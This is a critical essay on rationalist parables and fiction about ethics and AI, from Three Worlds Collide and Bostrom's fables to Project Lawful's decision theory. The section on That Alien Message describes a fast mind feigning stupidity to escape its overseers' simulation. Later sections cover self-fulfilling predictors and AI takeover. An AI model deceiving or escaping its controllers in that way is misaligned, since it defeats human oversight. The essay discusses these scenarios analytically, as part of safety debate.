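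This difference is real, though it may not satisfy people who dislike relativism. A Babyeater philosopher could say the same about his own word, and nothing outside the two species favors the human one. People who want morality to be objective usually want a reason that should persuade the Babyeater too. Yudkowsky thinks there isn't one, but offers an account of why the human can still call the Babyeater wrong.

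### Would good reasoners converge?

A moral realist, who thinks that moral facts hold for every mind, can reply that the Babyeaters don't reason perfectly. They rationalize, as their poem shows, and their morality began as a way of punishing mercy.

Commenters took up this dispute on the blog of the science fiction writer Peter Watts, who had recommended the serial before its endings appeared. His post, *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, called the story hilarious, compared it to Jonathan Swift and declared the aliens "radically cool." He also liked that the crew struggled to explain why eating babies is wrong. One commenter, DB, defended ideal observer theory, which holds that the correct moral judgment is the one a fully informed and unbiased observer would make. By that test, DB argued, the Babyeaters are simply wrong, and the Super Happies overreact to mild suffering. Another commenter objected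 that "mild" depends on what someone is used to, and that Bill Gates might suffer more on two bowls of rice a day than a starving man who saw the same ration as a windfall.

DB suggested making the Babyeaters feel their children's agony directly. This is a good test of the realist's position, but it might not work. Babyeater parents already love their children and think overcoming this love makes the act noble, so stronger sympathy could make the sacrifice seem greater. The Super Happies do share the feelings of everyone they meet, and they reach a conclusion DB rejects.

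Yudkowsky has also argued against convergence outside his fiction, in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in his essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He argues that when someone with a false belief makes wrong predictions, "reality hits back," but nothing comparable happens to someone with unusual values, who can be perfectly consistent and never run into trouble. A realist could answer that mathematicians agree about proofs without physical objects correcting them. But mathematicians start from shared axioms, and the two sides disagree about whether all reasoners share any moral axioms.

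### Did Yudkowsky load the dice?

The story can't settle that question, because Yudkowsky decided what the aliens would conclude. He also settled the argument's third step through the translation he chose. If the Babyeater word means "to eat children," then humans and Babyeaters are talking about different things. If the crew had instead translated it as "what one ought to do," the two species would be disagreeing about the same question, and at least one of them would be mistaken. The Babyeaters' behavior supports this translation. They use the word to praise, blame and give advice, and they send strangers a poem full of arguments, which would be odd if they thought the strangers were asking about something else. Yudkowsky can say that the Babyeaters are confused about this, as many humans are, but he needs to argue for that rather than rely on the vocabulary he gave them.

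Some of Watts's readers objected to the premise. One refused to believe that a crew whose own financial markets had stopped making sense could correctly interpret an entire alien civilization. DB replied that a thought experiment may have implausible parts if they serve its purpose. That is fair, but it helps only if those parts don't decide the result. Another reader mocked the compromise as compulsory baby-eating in exchange for art and jokes, and wondered how many species the Super Happies could blend with before they stopped being super happy.

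Yudkowsky's design of the Super Happies works against him in one respect. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fan-run wiki All The Tropes, points out that they have friends, make discoveries and explore space. A life of pure pleasure is usually criticized for lacking these things. Readers who side with the Super Happies therefore haven't missed the point, and the case for destroying Huygens is weaker than it would be if the alternative were an eternity of nothing but pleasure.

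### The law in Akon's society

The argument also assumes that humans share one set of values, and Yudkowsky makes that hard to believe in the fourth chapter. The Confessor, who is five centuries old, mentions that non-consensual sex was once illegal. Akon finds the old law quaint. The Confessor replies that when the younger generation legalized rape, he and others his age nearly tried to overthrow the government. He now leaves decisions to the young because he no longer trusts his own reactions.

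This short exchange dominated the comments on *Interlude with the Confessor*. Defenders said it was meant to be abhorrent. Akon is untroubled by a change that appalls the reader, just as the altered humans would be untroubled by what the Super Happies did to them. Yudkowsky explained that he imagined a society that had moved the boundaries of consent rather than abolished them. Sex there would carry no threat of injury or death, while kissing someone against their will might be a serious violation. He added a note to the chapter supporting the present law.

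One woman wished he had thought about how men use rape to torture and dominate women before mentioning it casually in a badly explained line. A commenter named Sullivan thought the example would inevitably make many women too uncomfortable to treat it as a hypothetical, whereas the typical male reader could be shocked and carry on. A later reader objected that the practice in the story takes a right away, while many of today's practices that would have offended earlier generations give people more rights.

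The critics are right about the execution, and Yudkowsky's explanation creates a further problem. If nobody in Akon's society experiences unwanted sex as a violation, people there may value consent as much as we do and have changed only their customs, in which case the passage doesn't show altered values. If some people do experience it as a violation, the society has abandoned something important, and Akon's amusement is hard to bear.

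The Confessor's deference is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's metaethics. If the Confessor and Akon mean the same thing by "right," one of them is mistaken about rape, and the Confessor has no good reason to assume that he is the one. If they mean different things, then humans born five centuries apart can be as alien to each other as the Babyeaters are to humans. The obvious solution is to tie "right" to coherent extrapolated volition and assume that Akon and the Confessor would agree if they were better informed.

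### Carlsmith on neighbors and aliens

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls the idea that human values converge on reflection a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis." Yudkowsky has argued that a future could lose nearly all its value if a powerful mind got even one part of human values wrong, for example by leaving out boredom and repeating a single perfect experience forever. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with that future. If slightly wrong values are as dangerous as Yudkowsky suggests, those friends are as alien to him as an AI that wants only paperclips. Someone who followed this reasoning through would trust nobody else with power, and eventually not even their own later self. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than the paperclip AI would, so he rejects that conclusion and uses it to show that something in the reasoning needs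 to change.

In a companion essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith considers how people should treat minds whose values they don't share. (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip AI.) He imagines a group of law-abiding, kindly humans who spend all their money on paperclips and keep neat boxes of them in their backyards. Their values are strange, but a liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He observes that in *Three Worlds Collide* Yudkowsky gave humanity a reason to intervene by having the aliens torture their children. If the Babyeaters had merely wasted their planets on paperclips, few readers would have wanted to send an army. On this view, people object to the harm the Babyeaters do to unwilling victims, and wouldn't intervene over a difference in values alone. Carlsmith credits Yudkowsky for having his humans look for ways to save the children and still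 preserve Babyeater culture.

This distinction also applies to the Super Happies, but only in part. By liberal standards, they shouldn't impose a cure for embarrassment or heartbreak on adults, and they could have offered it to each person who wanted it. Nobody in the story suggests this, which makes the choice between surrender and a supernova starker than it had to be. But the Lady 3rd's argument about children still applies. A child who screams over a broken finger hasn't agreed to a life with pain in it, and people who would invade the Babyeaters' worlds to save children from their parents can't easily object to the Super Happies intervening to spare human children pain.

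## Arguing by parable

In a parable, the author describes a simple case in which the right answer seems obvious, then invites readers to give the same answer in a case they find hard. This leaves less room for disagreement than a story like *Three Worlds Collide*, where the aliens have arguments of their own and readers disagree about who wins the argument.

Yudkowsky told Horgan in the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he writes stories because "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience." A parable is also meant to leave the reader with a conclusion about the real world.

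### The dragon

The clearest example of the form, Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002, reprinted in the Journal of Medical Ethics in 2005), is not about AI. It describes a kingdom where a dragon eats 100,000 people a day, the oldest first. The king builds railways to deliver the victims, and wise men say that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human. When a scientist proposes a missile that could kill the dragon, the king's adviser on morality gives a grand speech about dignity. Then a small boy says he wants his granny back, and the kingdom builds the missile.

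The dragon stands for aging, and Bostrom sets out the argument in a "Moral" at the end. He argues that the people in the fable have compelling reasons to kill the dragon, and that our situation with aging is "closely analogous and ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning the same in every way that matters morally. He concludes that we have compelling reasons to get rid of aging. Few readers will dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on whether the analogy holds.

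A simple way to check that second step is to list the features of the story that produce the verdict, meaning those that would change it if they were missing, and ask whether each one holds in the real case. One such feature is that the dragon kills people who want to live. Aging does too, killing about 70 people a minute by Bostrom's estimate. But the dragon's victims are "as vigorous and healthy as the young," so killing the dragon gives them good years at once. A drug that only postponed death might give people more years of illness, and Bostrom says he isn't arguing for that. The dragon is also a single enemy that one missile can destroy, whereas aging may have many causes.

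The adviser's speech borrows phrases, mostly word for word, from contemporary opponents of life extension such as the bioethicist Leon Kass. This is mockery, but it also implies that if a limited lifespan is a blessing, so is the dragon, which few people would accept. Kass could answer that growing old is different from being dragged onto a train. The dispute would then be about whether that difference matters, which is a better question than whether death is natural.

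In the fable, the missile is ready a week early, and launching it at once would save 700,000 people. But a miss would set the project back by about four years, during which roughly 146 million people would die. The king orders another week of checks, and he is right if they reduce the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

### The owl

Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with *The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows*, which recommends a very different attitude to a powerful new thing. A flock of sparrows wants an owl to help build nests and watch for the cat, so they go looking for an egg or an abandoned owlet. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. Pastus, an elder, replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult, so they should start by finding one. A few sparrows stay behind to work on taming, which is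 hard without an owl to practice on. They worry that the flock will return before they have worked out how to do it, and Bostrom doesn't say whether they succeed.

The two fables lead to different conclusions about haste because delay and failure have different consequences in each. In the kingdom, people die every day that the missile is late, and a miss leaves everyone roughly where they were. The sparrows lose only some convenience by waiting, and they can't send a grown owl away. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure diseases quickly could object that the sparrow fable leaves out the people who would die while AI is delayed.

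Pastus is wrong because owls eat sparrows, because a grown owl is stronger than the whole flock, and because the sparrows may not learn to tame it in time. The owl's appetite is the weakest part of the comparison, because it comes from the owl's species, whereas developers train an AI and have at least some influence over what it wants. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the book that an AI could come into conflict with people whatever its final goal. The fable instead assumes the conflict by making the AI a bird of prey.

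Developers have also had years of practice trying to control AI systems weaker than the ones they fear, as if the flock had brought home an owlet. That gives them an advantage over Scronkfinkle, but only if what works on an owlet also works on an adult owl.

### Humanity as the fast mind

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) puts the reader on the dangerous side. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and there are a thousand times as many potential Einsteins. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. They stop after a month and a half, having sent about 4.2 million bits. People arrange the bits in a grid and spend ten years on theories about it. To guard against fitting a theory to the data, they show gifted students only the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows and see how well the students' models predict the rest.

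A second grid arrives, and then more, each ten years after the last. They turn out to be frames of a video from a universe with five dimensions of space. Millennia later, people realize that creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock". Humanity lives in a simulation, and the creatures running it are slow and not very bright. People pretend to be stupid too, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and pay an alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The vials contain the aliens' equivalent of proteins, which build tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

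The story is a clever way to explain why a sealed computer might not contain a fast AI. Readers side with the humans and think through the escape with them before noticing that the humans represent the AI. In 2024 Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated video, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new text, according to the announcement on the EA Forum.

| In the story | For a real AI |
|---|---|
| Humans think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens | AI systems already read and write much faster than people, but by nothing like this factor |
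| The aliens see only the messages that humans send | Developers can read much of a model's written reasoning and examine its network, but can't be sure what it is planning |
| Humans want to get out and can agree on a plan | This depends on what training has produced |
| Humans can order proteins from a lab by message | Companies do make DNA and proteins to order |

The humans' wish to escape is the story's most important feature, and it is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky barely has to explain it, because readers know what people are like and would want the same. An AI might not care whether anyone lets it out. The story shows what a fast mind could do if it wanted to escape, but it gives no reason to think an AI would want to.

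Most of the argument about the story, though, has been over Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration." He argues that people waste most of what they see. In theory, one extra bit of data can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, but nobody comes close to using data that well.

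In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, checked this in detail. Two frames might be enough to work out that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object, since its markings shift in a regular way as it turns. A third could suggest that it is accelerating. Each later frame adds less. None of the frames shows that masses attract each other, because two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a meter apart in empty space, gravity moves each one about a nanometer in ten seconds, which is far less than a light breeze would move it and too little for any webcam to detect. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently from forgetting to divide the force by the apple's mass.)

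The AI would also have simpler explanations, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera being in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires a huge mass somewhere outside the picture, and Einstein's differs from it only in effects that astronomers needed telescopes to find. titotal ends by revealing that the pictures of an apple and some grass at the start of the post are computer graphics, made without either theory of gravity.

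The standard rule for weighing evidence explains why the frames can't favor relativity:

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton).

The two theories predict practically the same pictures of a falling apple, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds barely change. If the AI first thought Newton's theory was a thousand times more likely because it is simpler, it still thinks so after the third frame.

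This doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, who said only that the AI would think of relativity. titotal acknowledges that reading but finds it uninteresting, because having an idea is different from having a reason to believe it. titotal's rival explanation, the spaceship, also helps Yudkowsky a little because it is a step toward general relativity. Einstein reached the theory by noticing that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. Commenters argued over how much information a picture could hold. One thought the equations would fit in less than a kilobyte, while a photograph contains megabytes. Another replied that the AI would also have to guess that there was a camera, a planet and apples, which takes far more information than the equations do.

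The story's warning mostly holds up against titotal's criticism, because real AI systems don't have to work from three frames and learn from text that includes physics and psychology textbooks. titotal's broader point, that no amount of thinking replaces the right experiment, applies more to the vials in the mail, where the humans design new machinery for a universe they have never touched and it works the first time. Anyone who has worked in a laboratory will find this the hardest part of the story to believe, even though the humans have read the aliens' physics papers by then.

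### A prediction that makes itself true

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), Abram Demski, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, imagines a company building a machine that will predict everything from the weather to elections. An intern points out that people will act on its answers. If it predicts that shares will fall, people will sell and the shares will fall. Several answers could each come true once announced, so the machine's choice of answer will affect what happens, even if all its predictions are accurate.

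Suppose customers ask a forecasting machine whether their bank will fail. If it announces a 5 percent chance, they leave their money in place and the chance really is 5 percent, but if it announces 99 percent, they rush to withdraw and the chance really is 99 percent. Either forecast would be correct. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the stated probability *p* is correct, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.0475 for the 5 percent forecast and 0.0099 for the 99 percent one. A machine that chose the correct forecast with the smaller expected error would therefore announce 99 percent and almost certainly ruin the bank, even without any aim of harming it.

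This parable depends on people acting on the forecasts, which they already do. For example, lenders charge borrowers with low credit scores higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. It also depends on the machine favoring forecasts for their effects, which is much less certain. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a predictor could model a machine called Predict-O-Matic like any other object, without treating it as itself. It would then never take into account the effects of its own answers. A predictor trained only on old records would also have gained nothing from influencing events, because its answers couldn't change those records.

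But the machine may not need self-knowledge. If the company keeps training it on events that its own forecasts have affected, a habit of giving alarming answers about banks will score well, and training will strengthen that habit whether or not the machine understands why. The parable is most worrying for a predictor that learns from the world it is influencing. Demski describes this risk without a hungry owl or a captive who wants to escape, so his story is less gripping but easier to apply.

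### The chess player from Skewers

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, used parables throughout their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one, alien birds care about having the correct number of stones in their nests, much like the pebble-sorters. In another, evolution is a game between gods, and the god who made the first humans seems to have a weak position until very late. This second parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a clumsy early AI must remain harmless. But it doesn't show how often a clumsy beginning leads to world domination, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose the one species that managed it, rather than species like crows and dolphins that didn't.

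The style didn't help everyone. When Yudkowsky discussed these ideas with the journalist Ezra Klein, many commenters under the video complained that he was confusing and answered everything too technically or in metaphors. Readers on LessWrong were generally kinder about the book than about the long dialogues he posted later that year. One said the earlier dialogues had been useful drafts, since some of those near-rants ended up in the book in more polished form.

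*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is one of the later dialogues. Mr. Humman, of Skewers, Washington, believes he belongs to the top tier of chess players, and that within this tier nobody is really better than anyone else. A visiting International Master, Mr. Assi, agrees to play him. Humman gives himself a 40 percent chance, and Tessa, a young woman he meets at the grocery, looks up what this would mean. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, the expected score of a player rated *A* against one rated *B* is

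1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

Assi is rated at least 2400, so Humman would need a rating of about 2330. If he were at 1600, which is respectable for a small-town club, his expected score would be about 1 percent. Humman loses to Assi, who is editing an essay and playing two other people at the same time. Humman blames luck and proposes that they form a team so that he can cover Assi's weaknesses.

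Tessa then tries to interest Humman in the danger of superintelligent AI. He replies that humans are top-tier minds, so nothing could be much smarter than he is. He also cites comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Tessa answers that trade has costs. Assi would need longer to explain a position to Humman than to solve it himself, and a superintelligence might likewise find that people cost more to employ than they are worth. Two robots the size of mosquitoes kill Humman and Tessa while he is explaining how much he has to offer such a machine.

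Chess is a good comparison for the claim that one mind can be better than another in every respect. Humman is right that players have different strengths, but this matters less when the gap in skill is large. DeepMind's *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that in many games, players of middling skill can beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, but that such cycles are less common among the best players. A skeptic can answer that chess has fixed rules and a single way to win, and that running a factory or an army depends much more on information and luck.

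The chess comparison doesn't explain why the robots would harm people. Assi beats Humman because they are playing a game that only one of them can win. He is polite about it, lets children take his pieces, and gives Humman honest advice. His skill gives him no reason to harm anyone. Tessa does argue that an efficient economy run by machines might have no place for people, but that argument doesn't depend on chess.

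Several commenters noticed that the story drops its framing device halfway through. One had been enjoying Humman as a character and was sorry that his vanity about chess no longer mattered. Another called the story a "fractal parable" that makes its point in two paragraphs and then repeats it at greater length for anyone who missed it. Its estimated reading time on LessWrong is 42 minutes. A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky on practically everything thought the contempt in the writing made Humman seem like a straw man, and that nobody who disagreed would finish with a better opinion of the argument or its author.

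The defenders said that people do argue like Humman. One cited a post that offers comparative advantage as a reason to expect AI to go well, and attributed the view to people at DeepMind. Others thought the basic replies were worth spelling out because so few people do it. Both sides have a point, since an argument can be common and still deserve a better advocate than Humman. Someone also asked Yudkowsky whether he had ever checked that such posts have the effect he wants, which praise from people who already agree can't show.

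### The fleshlings

*On Fleshling Safety*, the other long dialogue, is about 23,000 words long and imitates the style of Stanisław Lem's *Cyberiad*. Yudkowsky recommends reading it as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, are traveling to Earth, where Trapaucius created life as an experiment billions of years ago. On his last visit, 20,000 years earlier, the "fleshlings" had bows and arrows. They couldn't multiply 64-bit numbers even after a lifetime of examples, so Trapaucius is sure they can't have built nuclear weapons. He is equally sure that they will obey him as their creator and hand over a share of their rare metals. The share he expects rises from a half to three-quarters during the debate.

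Trapaucius has seen human children listen to their parents, and concludes that humans share the robots' instinct to accept correction from their makers. Klurl replies that many other instincts, such as love or respect, would produce the same behavior toward parents but a different response to a robot demanding iridium. In Klurl's example of foxes and rabbits, Trapaucius assumes that evolution would make foxes eat less when rabbits are scarce, since otherwise they would all starve. But a fox that eats less leaves fewer cubs than foxes that eat more, so restraint tends to die out. Trapaucius had started from the result he would have chosen and then looked for a way for evolution to produce it.

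In the comments, Yudkowsky appears to say that he wrote the dialogue for people who think that training an AI gives it a reason to have the motives its developers want. The comparison supports him on one point, that good behavior in familiar situations is compatible with many different motives, which may lead to different behavior in a new situation.

The parable is weaker as a description of how developers work. Trapaucius never trained humans to obey him, left them alone for most of their history and didn't think their motives worth studying, whereas developers choose the examples, test the results and train again. One commenter observed that people who trust current models claim that training has taught these models to follow instructions well enough for practical purposes, and rarely claim, as Trapaucius does, that obedience is natural to every mind. The commenter compared this to Newton's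 theory of gravity, which is wrong in detail but was good enough to land people on the Moon. Another expected humanity to put far more effort into the problem than the two robots did, and someone else replied that humanity's record of preventing disasters is dismal.

The sharpest criticism was a counter-parable. In it, Oneicus and Twoicus discuss a machine that is about to produce a random number. Twoicus fears it will be 8,888,888,888. Oneicus thinks this very unlikely and gives increasingly silly reasons, which Twoicus refutes one after another. Then the machine displays 8,888,888,888. Twoicus looks wise, but he never had a reason to expect that number, and refuting Oneicus's arguments didn't make it more likely.

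The criticism is aimed at Klurl, whose guesses about humans keep turning out to be right because Yudkowsky and his readers already know about humans. A defender replied that Klurl doesn't predict these things and only objects when Trapaucius rules them out. A single real example is enough to support that objection, because it shows that an argument for impossibility must contain a mistake, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome was beforehand.

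The counter-parable needs the same check as the others. It works because Twoicus fears one number out of billions. If an AI's motives could go wrong in only one peculiar way, fear of that outcome would be just as poorly supported. Yudkowsky believes the reverse, that obedience is the single number and nearly every other outcome is a disaster. Developers would answer that they don't pick an AI's motives at random.

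## The ideal reasoner: Project Lawful and collaborative fiction

Yudkowsky began the serial *Project Lawful*, also called *planecrash*, in 2021 with a writer who uses the name lintamande. It contains his fullest picture of how an ideal reasoner would behave. Keltham, a young man from a world that trains everyone in probability and decision-making, dies in a plane crash and wakes up in a fantasy country ruled by Hell. He starts teaching its people mathematics, and they lie to him about where he is. Lintamande writes most of the people Keltham has to convince, whereas in his dialogues Yudkowsky writes both the character who is right and the one who is wrong.

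### How glowfic works

Glowfic is a cross between text role-play and a co-written story, in which authors take turns posting as their own characters. A commenter on *Rational actors don't respond to threats* explains that a picture beside each post shows the character's mood, with the character's name, a short description and the author's username below. An author can begin a scene without knowing how the other characters will respond.

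Alicorn, who wrote *Luminosity*, one of the earliest rationalist fan fictions, started glowfic with a writer called Kappa on the blogging site Dreamwidth. Their first thread, which Glowfic Wiki dates to September 2012, belongs to *Effulgence*, a set of linked stories that follows on from *Luminosity* and its sequel, *Radiance*. Alicorn opened a discussion board for writers of these stories in March 2014, and that July another participant coined the word "glowfic" because so many of the stories had titles about light. Alicorn also wrote threads with Yudkowsky about other visitors from Keltham's world, dath ilan, and later joined *Project Lawful* to write minor characters.

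Each of the two main authors contributed a fictional world. According to a comment in *ProjectLawful.com Eliezer's latest story past 1M words*, lintamande had already written many stories set in her version of Golarion, the world of the role-playing game Pathfinder. Yudkowsky had introduced dath ilan in an April Fools' Day post and used it in shorter threads. The serial's first thread, *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, has 4,482 posts. A reader who finished the whole serial in 2025 put it at 1.8 million words, nearly three times the length of HPMOR.

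### Lessons in a country ruled by Hell

Keltham arrives in Cheliax, where the government worships Asmodeus, the god of Hell. Carissa Sevar, a military wizard, reports him to her superiors, who give him a class of young students. The students' job is to learn as much science from him as they can before he discovers what Cheliax is really like. The government hopes to have tempted him into sharing its values by then. Keltham notices inconsistencies and keeps estimating the odds that he is the target of a conspiracy.

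In *Review Planecrash*, the most detailed assessment of the serial, L Rudolf L (2024) thinks its characters are competent in a way that fictional characters rarely are. The queen of Cheliax enjoys torture but spends much of her time annoyed by other people's mistakes. L Rudolf L considers Carissa by far the best character because she is driven and keeps choosing pain over stagnation. The serial takes the genre's rule about capable opponents further than HPMOR, where wizarding society is often dim.

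The lessons are real lectures with exercises. In one, Keltham imagines lining up four students at random and giving eight jellychips, a kind of sweet, to whoever is second. He asks how many each student should expect on average. They immediately answer two, since each has a one in four chance of getting eight. He had wanted them to go through all 24 possible orders. But teachers in dath ilan may not tell a child that a correct answer was reached the wrong way, so he has to find a problem where the shortcut fails.

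### What "Law" means

Keltham calls his subject Law, meaning the rules of belief and choice that any mind must at least approximate or lose by its own standards. He divides it into Validity (logic), Probability, Utility and Coordination. He is more confident that these rules hold in Golarion than that he can explain why its snowflakes have six sides, because another universe could have different physics but not different mathematics.

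The argument for Probability uses bets. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain. She should be willing to pay 6 coins for a ticket that pays 10 if it rains, and 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays 12 coins and is certain to get back only 10. This is a mistake by her own values, since she wanted the coins.

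A similar argument supports utility functions. A man who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. Someone with a utility function can't fall into this trap, because a number that rises with every swap can't return to where it began. Yudkowsky takes such results as a reason to expect a sufficiently advanced AI to look roughly as if it had a utility function, an expectation Iceman came to reject.

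The theorems prove less than Keltham's confidence suggests. They show that someone could exploit an inconsistent mind through a series of trades, but not that anyone will. A mind can also decline to rank some of its options and still avoid losing money, provided it never accepts something worse than an option it already turned down. Real reasoners also have limited time, and keeping all their beliefs consistent would take more computation than any brain has, so people and machines have to use shortcuts. The Law doesn't specify which shortcuts are worth using.

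L Rudolf L admires the system and thinks it gets a great deal right, but finds that it lacks the near-mathematical certainty claimed for it, particularly in its predictions about AI. In a later review of his own essay, he compares the system to a macroeconomic theory, because it sometimes gives coherent predictions but nobody can use it to mechanically calculate what will happen.

### Dividing what a group produces

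To teach fairness, Keltham imagines three people holding tokens numbered 2, 3 and 5. Any group of them receives jellychips equal to the product of their numbers, so all three together get 30. He asks what share the holder of the 5 should get.

The method is to have the three join one at a time, record how much each adds, and average each one's contribution over every possible order.

| Order of joining | The 2 adds | The 3 adds | The 5 adds |
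|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 2, 5, 3 | 2 | 20 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 5 | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 3, 5, 2 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 5, 2, 3 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 13 |

A student named Ione averages the wrong quantities, gets 15 for the 5, and realizes that her three answers won't add up to 30. Another student, Asmodia, corrects her and gets 13. Meanwhile, Carissa secretly asks the guards whether Asmodia is showing off to make herself hard to replace. They say she is just better at the problem. The reader has to follow the arithmetic and the conspiracy at once, which makes the lecture much livelier than a textbook.

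Economists call the result the Shapley value. Keltham gives four properties that a fair rule should have: identical contributors get identical shares, nothing is left over, the shares from two games add up when the games are combined, and anyone who adds nothing gets nothing. Only the Shapley value has all four. But a commenter on *Review Planecrash* pointed out that this doesn't make it Law in the way probability is. The woman with the rain tickets loses money, which leaves her worse off by her own standards, whereas someone who prefers a different way of sharing isn't worse off by theirs. L Rudolf L accepted the point. The same commenter mentioned an alternative, the ROSE value, which a reader devised while trying to predict how the serial would end.

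### How to answer an unfair offer

The best-known lesson is about people who disagree over what is fair. It uses the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the story, children in dath ilan play for 12 jellychips, but the reasoning is easier to follow with $10 and a fair share of $5.

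Anyone who knows that a responder will accept anything above zero will offer 1. A responder who refuses everything below 5 removes the temptation to be greedy, but if one player honestly believes that the fair offer is 5 and the other that it is 4.99, both go home with nothing.

Keltham's people accept unfair offers some of the time. When the offer is *x*, the proposer hopes to keep 10 − *x*, so the responder accepts with a probability slightly below

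5 / (10 − *x*).

For an offer of 4, the probability of acceptance is just under 5/6. The proposer would keep 6, so they get slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, while a fair offer would have brought them 5. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, works through this case with an acceptance rate of 83 percent and also reports how often people in one experiment accepted each offer. The table extends his rule to lower offers, with acceptance rates that fall further below the break-even limit as the offers get worse.

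| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Acceptance by real people | Proposer's average with real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.98 | 3.32 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.90 | 2.10 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 60% | 4.80 | 1.20 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 52% | 4.68 | 0.52 | 20% | 1.80 |

The proposer gains nothing by making an unfair offer, however low, and the responder still gets something out of most unfair offers. Real people respond to an offer of 4 much as the rule prescribes, but they punish lower offers far more severely. The children in the story learn that refusals aren't retaliation. Because everyone knows the rule, a child whose offer is refused doesn't take it as an insult, and the group gradually comes to agree on what is fair.

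The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which doesn't use probabilities. In its example, two players meet four times, and they score 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. If the other player demands a deal worth 9 to you and 14 to them, you should refuse, or everyone who understands how you decide will demand the same. But you can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for them, because they still get less than the 12 they would have got by being fair. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalized this, and the 2016 version turned it into a rule about how often to accept.

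The comments under the 2013 post explain why the probability has to be slightly below 5/6. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, which gives each player exactly what the other considers that player's fair share. But under that rule, a player loses nothing by making a greedy demand. A commenter imagined "pirates," who choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is the same either way, and a tiny penalty is enough to deter them from making greedy demands.

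The rule works only if the proposer knows about it in advance. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong user who ran a risk analytics team describes trying it on his boss. Before his annual review, he announced that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, with 90 percent probability if he got an average one, 70 percent if he got a poor one and 50 percent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

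Commenters found several problems. One observed that flatly refusing to stay for less than a fair rating would give the boss at least as strong an incentive. That is true, and the rule is better only when the two sides might honestly disagree. Another thought that colleagues in most other jobs would see it as a nasty game and trust him less. The percentages also needed to reflect what the company would save by underrating him, which he doesn't estimate. It's an entertaining test of the idea, but it mostly shows how much the children's game leaves out.

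### The decision theory underneath

Once the responder has been offered 4 dollars, refusing loses that money and gains nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, the responder should choose whatever act will cause the best result, which here means accepting. Keltham's people follow something closer to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Soares. Under that theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of the rule you follow, including its output in other people's predictions of you.

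L Rudolf L illustrates the difference with a selfish traveler stranded in a desert without a wallet. A driver who can tell whether people are lying offers a lift to the city for 10 dollars, payable on arrival. A traveler who follows causal decision theory knows that paying after the ride would bring no benefit, so the driver sees that a promise to pay is false and leaves. A traveler who follows functional decision theory would keep the promise, and so gets the ride and survives.

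This works because the driver can read the traveler. The less a proposer knows about how you decide, the less reason you have to turn down 4 dollars, and in a single anonymous game the proposer may know almost nothing. A proposer can also claim to have committed first, announcing that the offer is fixed and that your probabilities came too late. Yudkowsky would ignore such an announcement, but *Ultimatum Game* says that nobody has derived his answer from a formal theory. L Rudolf L thinks functional decision theory is a good idea but still underspecified, and notes that few academic philosophers have engaged with it.

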